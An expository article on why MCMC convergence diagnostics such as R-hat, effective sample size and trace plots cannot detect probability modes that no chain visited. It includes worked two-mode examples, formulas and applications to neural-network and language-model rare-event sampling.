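# What MCMC convergence diagnostics cannot see: modes that no chain visited

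## What does it mean for a chain to miss a mode?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for estimating properties of a probability distribution. A program takes a long random walk through the possible outcomes and averages some quantity along the way. The rules of the walk make it spend time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Statisticians use MCMC to fit models, physicists use it to compute properties of matter, and researchers now apply it to neural networks.

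Every real walk stops after finitely many steps, so users check whether it ran long enough with numerical checks called convergence diagnostics, such as R-hat and effective sample size. These diagnostics use only the walk's output. A region that the walk never entered contributes nothing to that output, however much probability it holds, so an estimate can pass the checks while leaving the region out.

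### The target and the walk

The target distribution, or target, is the distribution that the user wants to draw from. In most applications the user can calculate how probable one point is relative to another but not the absolute probability of either, because that would require a sum over every possible point. Metropolis and colleagues at Los Alamos introduced a way around this in 1953, when they simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, credits them with realizing that they could use any Markov chain with the same equilibrium distribution instead of imitating the real motion of the molecules. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current state. In MCMC, one run from one starting point is also called a chain.

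In each Metropolis step, the program proposes a move from the current point x to a new point y, using a symmetric rule (it is as likely to propose y from x as x from y). It then computes the ratio r = h(y)/h(x), where h is the target's density up to an unknown constant, which cancels. If r is 1 or more, the program moves to y. Otherwise it moves with probability r, and if it doesn't move, it records x again. If x is four times as probable as y, the program accepts every proposed move from y to x and a quarter of those from x to y, so in the long run it records x four times as often as y. In 1970, Hastings extended the rule to proposals that are not symmetric by adding a correction to the ratio, and the general version is called Metropolis-Hastings.

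The user then treats the draws as a sample and estimates the expectation of a quantity g under the target by averaging g over the n recorded points. To estimate the probability of an event, the user sets g to 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, so the average is the fraction of draws in which it happened. Successive draws resemble one another, so they are less informative than independent draws. In a toy example of Geyer's, where neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99, a run of 10,000 draws is about as useful as 50 independent ones.

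### A guarantee without a date

The mathematical justification for this is the ergodic guarantee that the average converges to the true expectation as the run length goes to infinity. The guarantee requires some conditions on the chain, and the important one here is irreducibility. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) run a Metropolis–Hastings chain over a language model's answers. They define irreducibility as the requirement that, for any set of outcomes with positive probability under the target, the proposals have a nonzero chance of eventually producing a member of that set. Their sampler meets this condition because it picks a random position in the current answer and regenerates everything from there on. Sometimes it picks the very beginning, so any answer can in principle follow any other in a single step.

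"Nonzero" and "eventually" put no limit on the waiting time. Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, write the guarantee as a bound. After t steps, the distribution of the chain's position differs from the target by at most b(t), which falls to zero as t grows. The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. But the formula for b(t) typically contains unspecified quantities, so the user cannot evaluate it at the step where the run stopped. There are exceptions, some for non-trivial samplers. Experience with other problems is a poor substitute, because the run lengths people have used span many orders of magnitude. Atchadé and Jacob cite a few dozen sweeps in the 1953 work and a trillion iterations in a recent study of electoral redistricting.

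We can infer little about a given run from the ergodic guarantee, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target has two regions, A with 80% of the probability and B with 20%. At each step, a chain in A has a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing into B, and a chain in B has a four-in-a-billion chance of crossing back. These rates balance, so the chain spends 80% of its time in A over trillions of steps, and the guarantee holds. But a run of a million steps that starts in A has only about one chance in a thousand of ever entering B, so almost every such run yields an average over A alone.

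### Modes and pseudo-convergence

Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, use "mode" to mean a well-separated region of the target that a chain does not leave within a feasible run. In everyday statistical usage a mode is a peak of the density, but that definition is awkward here because a chain gets trapped when it is hard to move from one place to another. A region may contain several local peaks, and if the chain can travel between two peaks in the time available, both belong to the same mode. Modes therefore depend on the sampler and the computing budget. For example, two regions may be separate modes when the budget is a million steps but a single mode when it is a trillion.

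A chain trapped in one mode still behaves like a proper sampler. Gu and colleagues treat it as drawing from the target restricted to that mode, and its averages converge to the expectations under this restricted distribution. Geyer calls this pseudo-convergence, in which the chain appears to have reached equilibrium but has done so only within the part of the space where it started. He reports that people who work on complicated problems describe samplers that seemed to be converging until, after weeks of running, they found a new part of the space and the results changed radically.

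Geyer prefers his own term to "multimodality", partly because several peaks do no harm when the troughs between them are shallow. Under the accept-or-reject rule, a proposal to move from a peak into a trough with half the peak's density is accepted half the time, so the chain soon crosses. If the trough's density is a billionth of the peak's, the chain almost never crosses unless its proposals are long enough to jump over the trough.

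His other reason is that pseudo-convergence also happens where there are no visible peaks, and he counts some cases in discrete spaces among the most alarming. In a discrete space, the sampler's moves determine which points are neighbours. Take a chain over ten-word sentences that changes one word per step, with a target that favours fluent text in either English or French. To get from English to French, the chain has to pass through half-translated mixtures, nearly all of them very improbable, so it keeps producing English. No single English sentence need be a conspicuous peak, and nobody reading a list of the draws would notice a trough. Gu and colleagues' definition also covers this case, because it depends on whether the chain leaves and doesn't require a visible peak.

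The missed mass, ε, is the share of the target's probability in modes that no chain visited. Coverage is the remaining share, 1 − ε. For a run that stays in region A, ε is 0.2.

### Two kinds of target in the study of neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks by sampling draw from two different kinds of distribution. In the older, statistical tradition, they sample the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data about equally well, and Bayesian statisticians treat them all as candidates. They give each setting a density proportional to its prior plausibility times the probability of the training data under that setting. The resulting distribution is called the posterior, and each draw from it is a complete network.

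A behaviour estimate is the average of some measured behaviour of a network over samples. When the samples are network weights, one example is the share of sampled networks that classify a particular blurred scan as a tumour. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, point out that people train Bayesian neural networks to get accurate and well-calibrated predictions, not to learn about the weights. They therefore advise summarizing the posterior distribution of the predictions.

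The other kind of target is a distribution over the prompts or outputs of one trained model, whose weights stay fixed. A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and running it repeatedly gives independent outputs without a chain. This works poorly for rare behaviour. If one output in a hundred million has the property of interest, a million ordinary draws will most likely contain none.

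Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* by changing the target. They estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories generates very hard-to-read completions of a fixed prompt. They multiply the model's probability for each completion by an exponential function of a readability score, which makes difficult text more common, and then run a Metropolis–Hastings chain on this tilted target. At each step the sampler cuts the current completion at some point, uses the model to generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Afterwards they reweight the draws to recover probabilities under the original model.

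Other work defines the distribution over prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a model output one particular rare token. Their chain changes the prompt one token at a time and favours prompts on which the model gives the rare token a high score. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model's answer exceeds a given length. They raise the length threshold in stages, and at each stage a chain explores only prompts whose answers pass it. The resulting estimate depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, which comes from the token geometry of a second language model. They warn against treating it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

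For chains like these, the missed mass ε is a share of the tilted or restricted target. A family of prompts may be a negligible part of the original distribution but half of the prompts that produce over-long answers. A chain that never finds that family has an ε of one half at that stage.

### Three errors and one error bar

A behaviour estimate can be wrong because the number of draws is finite. For example, Margossian and Gelman estimated the recovery time in an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school. Five repetitions with 4,000 draws each all gave a median of 1.85 days, but with 40 draws each, the five medians ranged from 1.79 to 1.86. This random error shrinks with the square root of the run length.

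Bias from the starting point is a separate problem. A chain usually does not start at a draw from the target, and this biases its early steps. Margossian and Gelman describe an idealized continuous-time sampler that moves from one normal distribution to another. If the starting distribution has mean μ₀ and the target has mean μ, the gap remaining at time t is (μ₀ − μ)e^(−t), which shrinks fast but never reaches zero. Users commonly discard the first part of each run to remove most of the bias. Running more chains does not reduce it, because averaging chains that share a bias leaves it unchanged. Geyer is not very worried about this bias because, in an average over n steps, it falls in proportion to 1/n while the random error falls only in proportion to 1/√n. A run a hundred times longer therefore has a hundredth of the bias and a tenth of the random error.

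His argument assumes that the run is long compared with the time the chain takes to move around the whole target. If the chain stays in one mode for the entire run, the discrepancy does not fall like 1/n or at any other useful rate. The standard decomposition, in which expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance, has no separate term for the effect of a missed mode. For a chain with a fixed start, the effect counts mostly as bias. It deserves separate treatment because neither discarding early draws nor running longer within any feasible budget reduces it.

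Let m₁ be the average behaviour in the modes that the chains visited, correctly weighted, m₂ the average in the modes they missed, and ε the total probability of the missed modes. The true average is (1 − ε)m₁ + εm₂, but the chains estimate m₁, so the error is ε(m₁ − m₂). If the networks or texts in the missed modes behave like those in the visited ones, the error is harmless for this behaviour, but it may be serious for another behaviour measured on the same draws.

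The usual error bar covers only random error. It comes from the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE), which is the standard deviation of the measured quantity divided by the square root of the effective sample size. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the MCMC draws. Both the standard deviation and the effective sample size are estimated from the MCMC draws. Margossian and Gelman note that the effective sample size does not account for bias, and that "no good estimator of the bias exists".

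In the example with two regions, suppose the behaviour occurs in 1% of cases in A and 50% of cases in B, so the true rate is 10.8%. A million-step run that stays in A, with an effective sample size of 10,000, gives an estimate near 1% and a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A run ten times as long would very probably also stay in A, and its interval would be about a third as wide, around the same wrong figure.

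## What do R-hat, effective sample size and trace plots measure?

Some standard convergence diagnostics compare early draws with late ones, and others compare chains with one another. Effective sample size depends mainly on how closely each draw resembles the ones before it.

### Looking at a single chain

A trace plot graphs the sampled value against the step number. The plot slopes while the chain is still moving away from its starting point and is flat where the chain got stuck for a while. If the chain moves freely, the plot is a band of noise with constant height and width.

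Geweke's test, from 1992, turns part of this inspection into a calculation. Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, describe it as a test of whether two separate sections of one chain have the same mean. The sections are usually the first 10% and last 50% of the run. A clear difference means the chain was still drifting. To judge the difference, the user has to estimate how much each section's mean varies by chance, taking into account the correlation between successive draws.

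A chain that stays in one mode for its whole run has a level trace, and its early and late means agree. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with two chains that each look stable but sit at different heights, which becomes apparent only when both are plotted on the same axes. They therefore recommend running at least four chains by default, started from widely different points.

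Gelman and Rubin, in *Gibbs Sampler Gives False Sense of Security*, found the suggestion to run several chains in work from 1959, but no general method for drawing inferences about a target distribution from several runs of finite length. They published one in 1992, and statisticians now call its central statistic R-hat. R-hat is more practical than trace plots for a model with several thousand parameters, because nobody can inspect a plot for each one.

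### R-hat as a ratio of two variance estimates

R-hat applies to one number at a time, such as a parameter or a measured behaviour. Suppose there are M chains, each with N draws left after the user discards the early part. The user computes the sample variance of the quantity inside each chain, s_m², and averages these to get the within-chain variance:

W = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_M²) / M

The between-chain variance B depends on the mean of each chain, θ̄_m, and the mean of all the draws together, θ̄:

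B = N/(M − 1) × Σ (θ̄_m − θ̄)²

The factor N puts B on the same scale as W, because the mean of N independent draws has only 1/N of the variance of a single draw. A weighted average of W and B gives the pooled estimate V, and R-hat is the square root of the ratio of V to W:

V = (N − 1)/N × W + B/N

R-hat = √(V/W)

In the two regions from before, a behaviour occurs in 1% of cases in A and 50% in B. Each draw scores 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. If the probability of a 1 is p, the score has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 in A and 0.25 in B. If three long chains are stuck in A and one is stuck in B, W is therefore about 0.070. The chain means are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.50, so B/N is about 0.060. V is then about 0.130 and R-hat is about 1.36.

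Gelman and Rubin's reasoning, as Vehtari and colleagues and Vats and Knudson report it, is that V and W both estimate the variance of the quantity under the target but err in opposite directions. W is usually too small because a chain that has not yet explored the whole target varies less than the target does. Vats and Knudson give the expected sample variance of one chain as N/(N − 1) times the difference between the target variance, σ², and the variance of that chain's mean. V corrects for this shortfall by adding B/N, which estimates the variance of the mean. If the starting points were draws from the target, V would be correct on average. If they are overdispersed, meaning more spread out than the target, the chain means are still too far apart and V is too large.

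Under these conditions the true variance should lie between W and V, and an R-hat near 1 means that W and V are nearly equal. In the example the true variance is 0.108 × 0.892, or about 0.096, which is between 0.070 and 0.130. But if all four chains start in A and stay there, V and W are both near 0.0099, about a tenth of the true value, and R-hat is 1.00. V is supposed to overestimate the variance, but here it underestimates it because the starting points were not overdispersed.

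To choose overdispersed starts, the user has to know roughly where the target lies, which is part of what the chains are run to find out. In *Nested $\hat{R}$*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) worked out how much spread is enough for a normal target and an idealized sampler. They found that the required variance of the starts grows with the squared distance between the starts' average and the target's mean, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure that distance in practice.

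R-hat was originally called the potential scale reduction factor. Gelman and Rubin interpreted it as the factor by which the spread of the draws might still shrink if the runs continued forever. Vehtari and colleagues argue that this interpretation does not hold in general, because chains do not always start far apart and steadily come together. The early steps may pull every chain into the centre of the distribution and later steps may spread them out again, so R-hat can dip towards 1 well before the chains have converged.

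### What the refinements repair

If every chain drifts upwards at the same rate, the chain means agree and the original R-hat stays low. The standard remedy is now to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that B includes the difference between early and late draws. Vehtari and colleagues tested this on simulated normal draws with the same linear trend added to every chain. The unsplit version missed the trend. With a cut-off of 1.01, split R-hat detected trends that accounted for 2% or more of the total variance.

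Heavy tails cause a different failure. A few enormous values can dominate a variance, and for some distributions, such as the Cauchy, the variance is infinite. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four Cauchy chains of 1,000 draws each and moved one of them two units to the right, and split R-hat stayed very close to 1. They propose rank normalization. The user pools all S draws, replaces each value by its rank r, and converts the rank to a normal score:

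z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S − 1/4))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 4,000 draws, the largest value gets a score of about 4, however extreme it is. The user then computes split R-hat from the scores.

Vehtari and colleagues also suggest plotting a histogram of each chain's ranks in the pooled sample, because the trace plot of a long run is too dense to read. If the chains have the same distribution, every histogram is roughly flat. In one simulation with 250 draws per chain, they shifted one of four chains by half a standard deviation. Split R-hat was 1.05, below the old limit of 1.1, but the shifted chain was obvious in the rank plots.

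Chains can also have the same centre but different spreads, for example when one never reaches the tails. Their means agree, so B is small. When Vehtari and colleagues gave one chain a third of the variance of the other three, ordinary split R-hat did not detect the difference. Folding replaces each draw with its distance from the overall median, so a narrow chain has a lower mean than the others. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing rank-normalized split R-hat with and without folding and reporting the larger value.

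Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, constructed chains that pass even this pair of checks. Three chains follow a skewed exponential distribution and the fourth a uniform distribution, with the same mean and the same average distance from the median. They admit that such cases may never come up in practice, but their solution is simple. Pick a value x, score each draw 1 if it is at most x and 0 otherwise, and compute R-hat on the scores. If F_j(x) is the probability that a draw from chain j is at most x, then for stationary chains this local R-hat estimates

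R(x) = √(1 + Σ_{j<k} (F_j(x) − F_k(x))² / (M Σ_j F_j(x)(1 − F_j(x))))

R-hat-infinity is the largest value over all x. The value it estimates equals 1 only if every chain has exactly the same distribution for the quantity in question, which leaves little to improve in one-dimensional comparisons between chains. But the formula compares the chains' distribution functions F_j with each other and not with the target's, so the estimated value is also exactly 1 when all four chains are in region A.

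When a model has many parameters, chains can agree on each one separately but disagree on how they vary together. Moins and colleagues compared a chain in which two parameters were independent with one in which their correlation was 0.9. An older multivariate version of R-hat mostly stayed between 1 and 1.01, while a multivariate version of R-hat-infinity detected the difference. Treating all directions of dependence equally requires calculating R-hat-infinity 2^(d − 1) times for d parameters, which Moins and colleagues did for up to six parameters.

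Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *$R^*$*, handle many parameters by training a classifier to predict which chain a draw came from. If the chains have converged to a common distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance. They recommend using two kinds of classifier, gradient-boosted trees and random forests. Because these output probabilities, the user gets a range of R* values and checks whether it includes 1. Moins and colleagues consider this a drawback because a histogram is harder to act on than a single number.

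### Effective sample size and the Monte Carlo standard error

Agreement between chains does not settle how precise an average is. For that, users estimate the effective sample size (ESS). If ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart, a single chain of N draws has

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

When the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, the denominator is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.99 it equals 199, which is why the 10,000 draws in Geyer's toy example had an ESS of about 50. Some samplers tend to jump from one side of the distribution to the other, which makes neighbouring draws negatively correlated. The denominator can then fall below 1, in which case the ESS for the mean exceeds the number of draws.

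The Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE), which sets the width of the usual error bar, is the formula for n independent draws, σ/√n, with the ESS in place of n:

MCSE = σ/√ESS

The user has to estimate the correlations from the chains, and at long lags the estimates are mostly noise. Vehtari and colleagues follow a rule of Geyer's that adds the correlations in neighbouring pairs and stops when a pair's sum is no longer positive. They also build the comparison between chains into the estimate. With ρ̂_{t,m} for the estimated correlation at lag t in chain m, the combined value is

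ρ̂_t = 1 − (W − average of s_m² ρ̂_{t,m}) / V

If the chains agree, V is close to W and the formula roughly averages their separate correlations. If they disagree, V is much larger than W and the combined correlation stays high at every lag. The ESS of chains stuck in different modes therefore falls to about the number of modes they found. Three chains in A and one in B would have an ESS of about 2 however long they ran, while the ESS calculated from any one of them could be in the thousands. A low ESS can reveal multimodality, but only if the chains found more than one mode.

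Each quantity estimated from a run has its own ESS. Vehtari and colleagues distinguish bulk-ESS, calculated from the normal scores, from tail-ESS, the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. In 4,000 draws from a 50-dimensional Cauchy distribution, the worst coordinate had a tail-ESS of 34. In 4,000 draws from a textbook model of treatment effects in eight schools, the parameter that describes how much the effects vary had a bulk-ESS of 67 and a tail-ESS of 82. After they rewrote the model with different parameters, every ESS was above 400. For a behaviour estimate, the relevant ESS is the one for that behaviour's scores.

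They also suggest plotting ESS against the number of draws. ESS should grow in proportion to the number of draws. If it levels off or falls, running the same sampler for longer will probably not help.

### Where 1.1 and 1.01 come from

For many years the usual rule was to stop sampling when R-hat fell below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues attribute this threshold to Gelman and Rubin's 1992 paper. Vats and Knudson quote it from a 2004 textbook by Gelman and co-authors. The textbook calls values below 1.1 acceptable for most examples but advises more precision for the final analysis of a critical problem. Vats and Knudson also sampled 100 papers that cited the 1992 paper in 2017, and found that 43 used a threshold of 1.1 and ten used a higher one.

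Vats and Knudson worked out what such a number implies about precision. Suppose that M chains have converged and have a combined effective sample size of ESS, so that each contributes ESS/M. The variance of one chain's mean is then σ²M/ESS. B/N estimates this variance and W estimates σ², so (B/N)/W is roughly M/ESS, and

R-hat ≈ √(1 + M/ESS)

An R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to an ESS of about five draws per chain, which Vats and Knudson consider far too few. They prefer to choose the precision first and derive the cut-off from it. For the 95% confidence interval for a mean to be a tenth as wide as the target's standard deviation, the ESS must be at least 1,537, and with three chains R-hat must be below 1.000976. They also replace B, which is noisy when there are only a few chains, with an estimate based on averages over blocks of consecutive draws. This estimate makes the rule's stopping point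 less variable and works even for a single chain.

Vehtari and colleagues chose the cut-off of 1.01 based on more than 25 years of experience and on simulations. When they shifted one of four chains, a limit of 1.1 detected only shifts of at least one standard deviation, while a limit of 1.01 detected shifts of a third of a standard deviation. They also require a total ESS above 400, or 50 for each half of four split chains, because R-hat is unreliable when the variance estimates it uses are poor. By Vats and Knudson's formula, an R-hat of 1.01 also corresponds to about 50 effective draws per chain, so the two conditions are similarly strict.

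For the usual set-up, the theory of Moins and colleagues gives a cut-off of nearly 1.01, although they describe the choice of that number as unprincipled. With four converged chains, their local R-hat exceeds 1.01 in about 4% of cases when the ESS is 400 and in 57% when it is 100. With 100 chains and an ESS of 400, a 5% false-alarm rate would require a cut-off of 1.144. An R-hat value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of chains and the ESS.

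Researchers disagree somewhat about whether R-hat adds anything to ESS. Vats and Knudson conclude that the two are the same method for estimating a mean. Vehtari and colleagues treat them as separate checks, R-hat for whether the chains mixed and ESS for whether there are enough draws. Margossian and colleagues accept the algebraic link but object that ESS assumes chains that have already converged, so the link explains little about R-hat as a warning of bias. Their objection seems right when the goal is to find modes. When chains sit in different modes, B/N reflects the distance between the modes and, unlike ordinary random error, does not shrink with more draws.

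### Many short chains

The same formula explains why R-hat is a poor guide when many short chains run in parallel. A graphics processor can run thousands of chains at once, so each chain needs to contribute only a draw or two after its warm-up, the early phase that the user discards. But if each chain has one effective draw, R-hat is about √2, or 1.41, even after a perfect warm-up. In one test, Margossian and colleagues ran 512 chains on a two-dimensional target and reached the precision they wanted one step after the warm-up, but R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 steps.

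They trace the problem to two components of the variance between chain means. One comes from the different starting points and vanishes as those points lose their influence on the chains. The other comes from the random path each chain takes and shrinks only with longer sampling. Nested R-hat separates the two by grouping chains that share a starting point but use different random numbers, then comparing the group means. Averaging over a group of M chains divides the path component by M but leaves the starting-point component unchanged. With one draw per chain, the path component adds exactly 1/M to the ratio under the square root, so groups of 128 lower the floor from 1.41 to about 1.004.

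Nested R-hat requires the chains in each group to share a starting point, so the user has to plan for it before the run. Its value still depends on where the groups start. If they all start near the same mode, their means will agree.

### Which chains agree with which

A large R-hat shows that the chains differ, but not how. Perhaps no chain is mixing well, one chain is away from the others, or two groups of chains have each settled into a different mode. Gu and colleagues designed the convergence graph to distinguish these cases. They compute R-hat for each pair of chains, draw each chain as a point, and join two points if their R-hat is below a chosen limit. Their software sets this limit to 1.05 by default, because R-hat is noisier when computed from two chains than from four or more. With several parameters, they can require R-hat to be below the limit for all of them or for at least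 one.

They distinguish three patterns:

- In global agreement, edges connect all the chains, directly or through other chains.
- In local agreement, the chains form two or more groups with no edges between them, and every group has at least two members.
- In the pattern with isolated chains, at least one chain has no edges. It may have found a mode that no other chain visited, or it may have failed to mix.

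Gu and colleagues tried the graph on a model of how the drug remifentanil spreads through the body, fitted to data from 65 people. The model has two compartments whose labels can be swapped without changing the predicted drug concentrations. Ordinary R-hat was between about 8 and 18 for the four parameters that the swap affects, which would normally suggest a failed run. The graph showed a group of five chains and a group of three, and no pairwise R-hat for these parameters exceeded 1.007 within either group. Both modes predict the same concentrations, so a run that missed one mode would still have predicted the concentrations correctly.

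The number of chains that end up in each mode depends on the starting points and the sampler as well as the target, so it is not an estimate of the mode's probability. On a test target with two equal peaks, eight chains also split five to three.

Gu and colleagues point out that global agreement can occur when the chains have explored every mode of the target, but also when they have all stayed in the same one. The graph separates modes that different chains found, but it contains no points for a mode that no chain found.

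In the table below, the draws include their step numbers and chain labels. Moins and colleagues suggest applying R-hat-infinity to the log-likelihood when there are many parameters. This adds some information about the target distribution, but only at points that a chain visited.

| Diagnostic | What it compares | Failure it can reveal | Anything besides the draws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace plot | Values at successive steps, in one or more chains | Drift, sticking, chains at different levels | No |
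| Geweke's test | Means of an early and a late section of one chain | Drift | No |
| Original R-hat | Variance between chains and within chains | Chains with different means | No |
| Split R-hat | The same variances, for half-chains | Drift shared by all chains | No |
| Rank-normalized R-hat | The same variances, for normal scores | Different locations despite heavy tails | No |
| Folded R-hat | The same variances, for distances from the median | Chains with unequal spread | No |
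| Rank plot | Each chain's ranks in the pooled sample | Different locations or spreads | No |
| R-hat-infinity | Each chain's share of draws below every value x | Any difference between chains in the distribution of one quantity | No |
| R* | A classifier's guesses and the true chain labels | Differences that involve several parameters at once | No |
| Nested R-hat | Means of groups of chains | Short chains that still depend on their starts | Yes, groups with shared starting points |
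| ESS | Draws at increasing distances along a chain, and chains with one another | Slow movement, too few effective draws | No |
| MCSE | Spread of the draws and their ESS | Too much random error in an average | No |
| Convergence graph | R-hat for every pair of chains | Groups of chains in different modes, isolated chains | No |

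## How can chains agree and still be wrong?

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −5 and +5, each with variance 1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 26, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 25 from each peak's distance from the mean. Suppose also that four chains each settle in one of the two modes, explore it thoroughly and never cross to the other.

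Each chain's draws have variance 1, so the within-chain variance W is 1, and R-hat depends only on how many chains are in each mode. With two chains in each mode, the chain means are 5, 5, −5 and −5, and their squared distances from the overall mean sum to 100. Dividing by M − 1 = 3 gives B/N = 33.3, so V is about 34.3 and R-hat is about 5.9. With three chains at +5 and one at −5, the overall mean is 2.5, B/N is 25 and R-hat is about 5.1. With all four at +5, the chain means differ only by random error and R-hat is about 1.0.

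| Chains at +5 and at −5 | R-hat | Mean of all draws | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

R-hat is lowest where the estimate is worst. The even split has the highest R-hat of the three, but it gives the correct mean because the errors of the two pairs happen to cancel.

The error bar doesn't reveal the problem either. If the four chains at +5 have a total ESS of 1,000, the MCSE is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, and the 95% interval is about 4.94 to 5.06. The true mean is about 158 standard errors from the estimate.

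Chains that miss a mode can still estimate some averages correctly. The average of x² is 26 within either mode and 26 over the whole target, so the four chains at +5 get it right. R-hat is about 1.0 for both x and x², and the user cannot tell from the draws that the estimate for x² is good and the estimate for x is badly wrong.

In the case with three chains in one mode and one in the other, an analyst might take the lone chain at −5 for a failed run and drop it. R-hat would then fall from 5.1 to about 1.0, while the error would double from 2.5 to 5. This risk is practical. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) cites four papers published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2025 and 2026 that rely on a small set of diagnostics to assess convergence or to select which chains to keep. That doesn't mean any of the four missed a mode.

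### Why the chains stay where they are

At 0, halfway between the peaks, the density is 2e^(−12.5) times its height at a peak, or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. (The factor of 2 is there because both normal distributions contribute equally at the midpoint.)

A chain that moves one unit at a time needs five downhill moves to get from 5 to 0. The Metropolis rule accepts each with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, which is 61% for the move from 5 to 4, then 22%, 8%, 3% and 2%. Their product is again 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. The rule accepts every proposed move back towards 5, so a chain that has gone two or three units down the slope nearly always returns.

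If the sampler draws each proposal uniformly from within one unit of the current point, a chain that has settled in the upper mode has about a 1.2 in a million chance of crossing the midpoint at each step. A run of 10,000 steps therefore has about a 1% chance of crossing. The chance per step falls sharply as the peaks move apart, and with peaks at −8 and +8 it is about 8 in a million billion.

The short steps matter as much as the gap. The sampler would always accept a jump from 5 to −5, because the two points have the same density. In one dimension, a user who knew about the second peak could lengthen the proposed steps. But with hundreds of parameters, a long jump in a random direction will almost always land where the density is low.

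### Simulations with all chains in one mode

Matsui Smola ran a similar experiment in ten dimensions. The target was an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred 8 units on either side of the origin. Four chains started close to one centre and took 20,000 steps each. They used the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the slope of the density to push proposals towards more probable points, then accepts or rejects them as usual. None reached the other half of the target.

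Over 30 repetitions, the largest rank-normalized split R-hat for any coordinate was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858. Both meet the recommendations of Vehtari and colleagues, who call for an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. Yet in each coordinate, the centre of the visited mode is about 2.5 away from the true mean of 0. Even at the smallest ESS, the MCSE is only about 0.014, so the chains' estimate of the mean is off by roughly 176 standard errors.

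Matsui Smola deliberately started all the chains in one mode, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens to users who spread out their starting points. Neither short runs nor outdated diagnostics explain the result, because the runs were long enough by the usual standards and the diagnostics were the current versions, which include the repairs for heavy tails and drifting chains.

Vats and Knudson tested whether a stricter threshold would help. Their target has one peak at 0 with variance 2 and another at 10 with variance 0.5, each with half of the probability. They started five chains in the first mode with short proposals. They derived a cut-off of 1.001625 from the precision they wanted, and the chains met it after 4,100 steps without reaching the second mode. The ordinary R-hat also indicated convergence too early.

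The stricter R-hat cut-off fails to detect unvisited modes because it only requires more effective draws. Four chains in the same mode have an R-hat of about 1.002 at an ESS of 1,000 and about 1.0002 at an ESS of 10,000. If they run long enough, they will satisfy any cut-off above 1 without leaving the mode.

A lower cut-off does help with a different kind of false agreement, caused by runs that are too short. In another test, Vats and Knudson ran three chains for 150 steps on a single-peaked distribution with moderately heavy tails and discarded the first half of each chain. R-hat was 1.0053, although the estimated density was far from the truth. Using their own version of R-hat and the stricter cut-off, they continued sampling to 2,350 steps and got a better estimate. In Margossian and Gelman's influenza example, R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 in the repetitions with 40 draws and was 1.00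 in all those with 4,000. More draws will expose agreement that arose by chance in small samples, but when all the chains are in one mode, they really do agree, and more draws only make their agreement closer.

Vats and Knudson also repeated the two-peak test with much longer proposals, so that chains could jump between the modes. In 500 repetitions with a single chain each, the strict cut-off usually led to stable estimates, whereas cut-offs of 1.1 and 1.01 stopped the runs too early. But in two of the 500 repetitions, the chain stayed in one mode throughout. They conclude that users have to choose a sampler that explores the target adequately before they analyse its output. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the output is the main evidence of how well the sampler explores.

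### Disagreement and shared error

Matsui Smola gives an identity that explains the pattern in the table. Let δ_i be the discrepancy between the distribution of chain i and the target, for C chains, and let δ̄ be the average of these discrepancies. Then

(1/C) Σ ‖δ_i‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/C) Σ ‖δ_i − δ̄‖²

The left side is the average squared discrepancy from the target, which is what the user wants to know. The last term measures how much the chains disagree. The remaining term, ‖δ̄‖², is the error they share.

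Each vector δ_i gives the differences between a chain's averages and the target's for a large family of functions. Its length ‖δ_i‖ is the largest of these differences among functions of a standard size. The identity is the rule that a mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The cross terms vanish because the deviations δ_i − δ̄ add up to zero, so the chains need not be independent.

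In the simplest case, the only function is x itself, and each δ_i is the error in one chain's mean. In the two-Gaussian example, every chain's mean is off by 5 in one direction or the other, so the left side is always 25. With two chains in each mode, the shared error is 0 and the disagreement is 25. With three in one mode and one in the other, the squared shared error is 2.5², or 6.25, and the disagreement is 18.75. With all four in one mode, the squared shared error is 25 and the disagreement is 0. Of these two terms, R-hat uses only the disagreement (B/N is the same sum divided by C − 1 instead of C), so it falls to 1 when all the chains are wrong in the same way.

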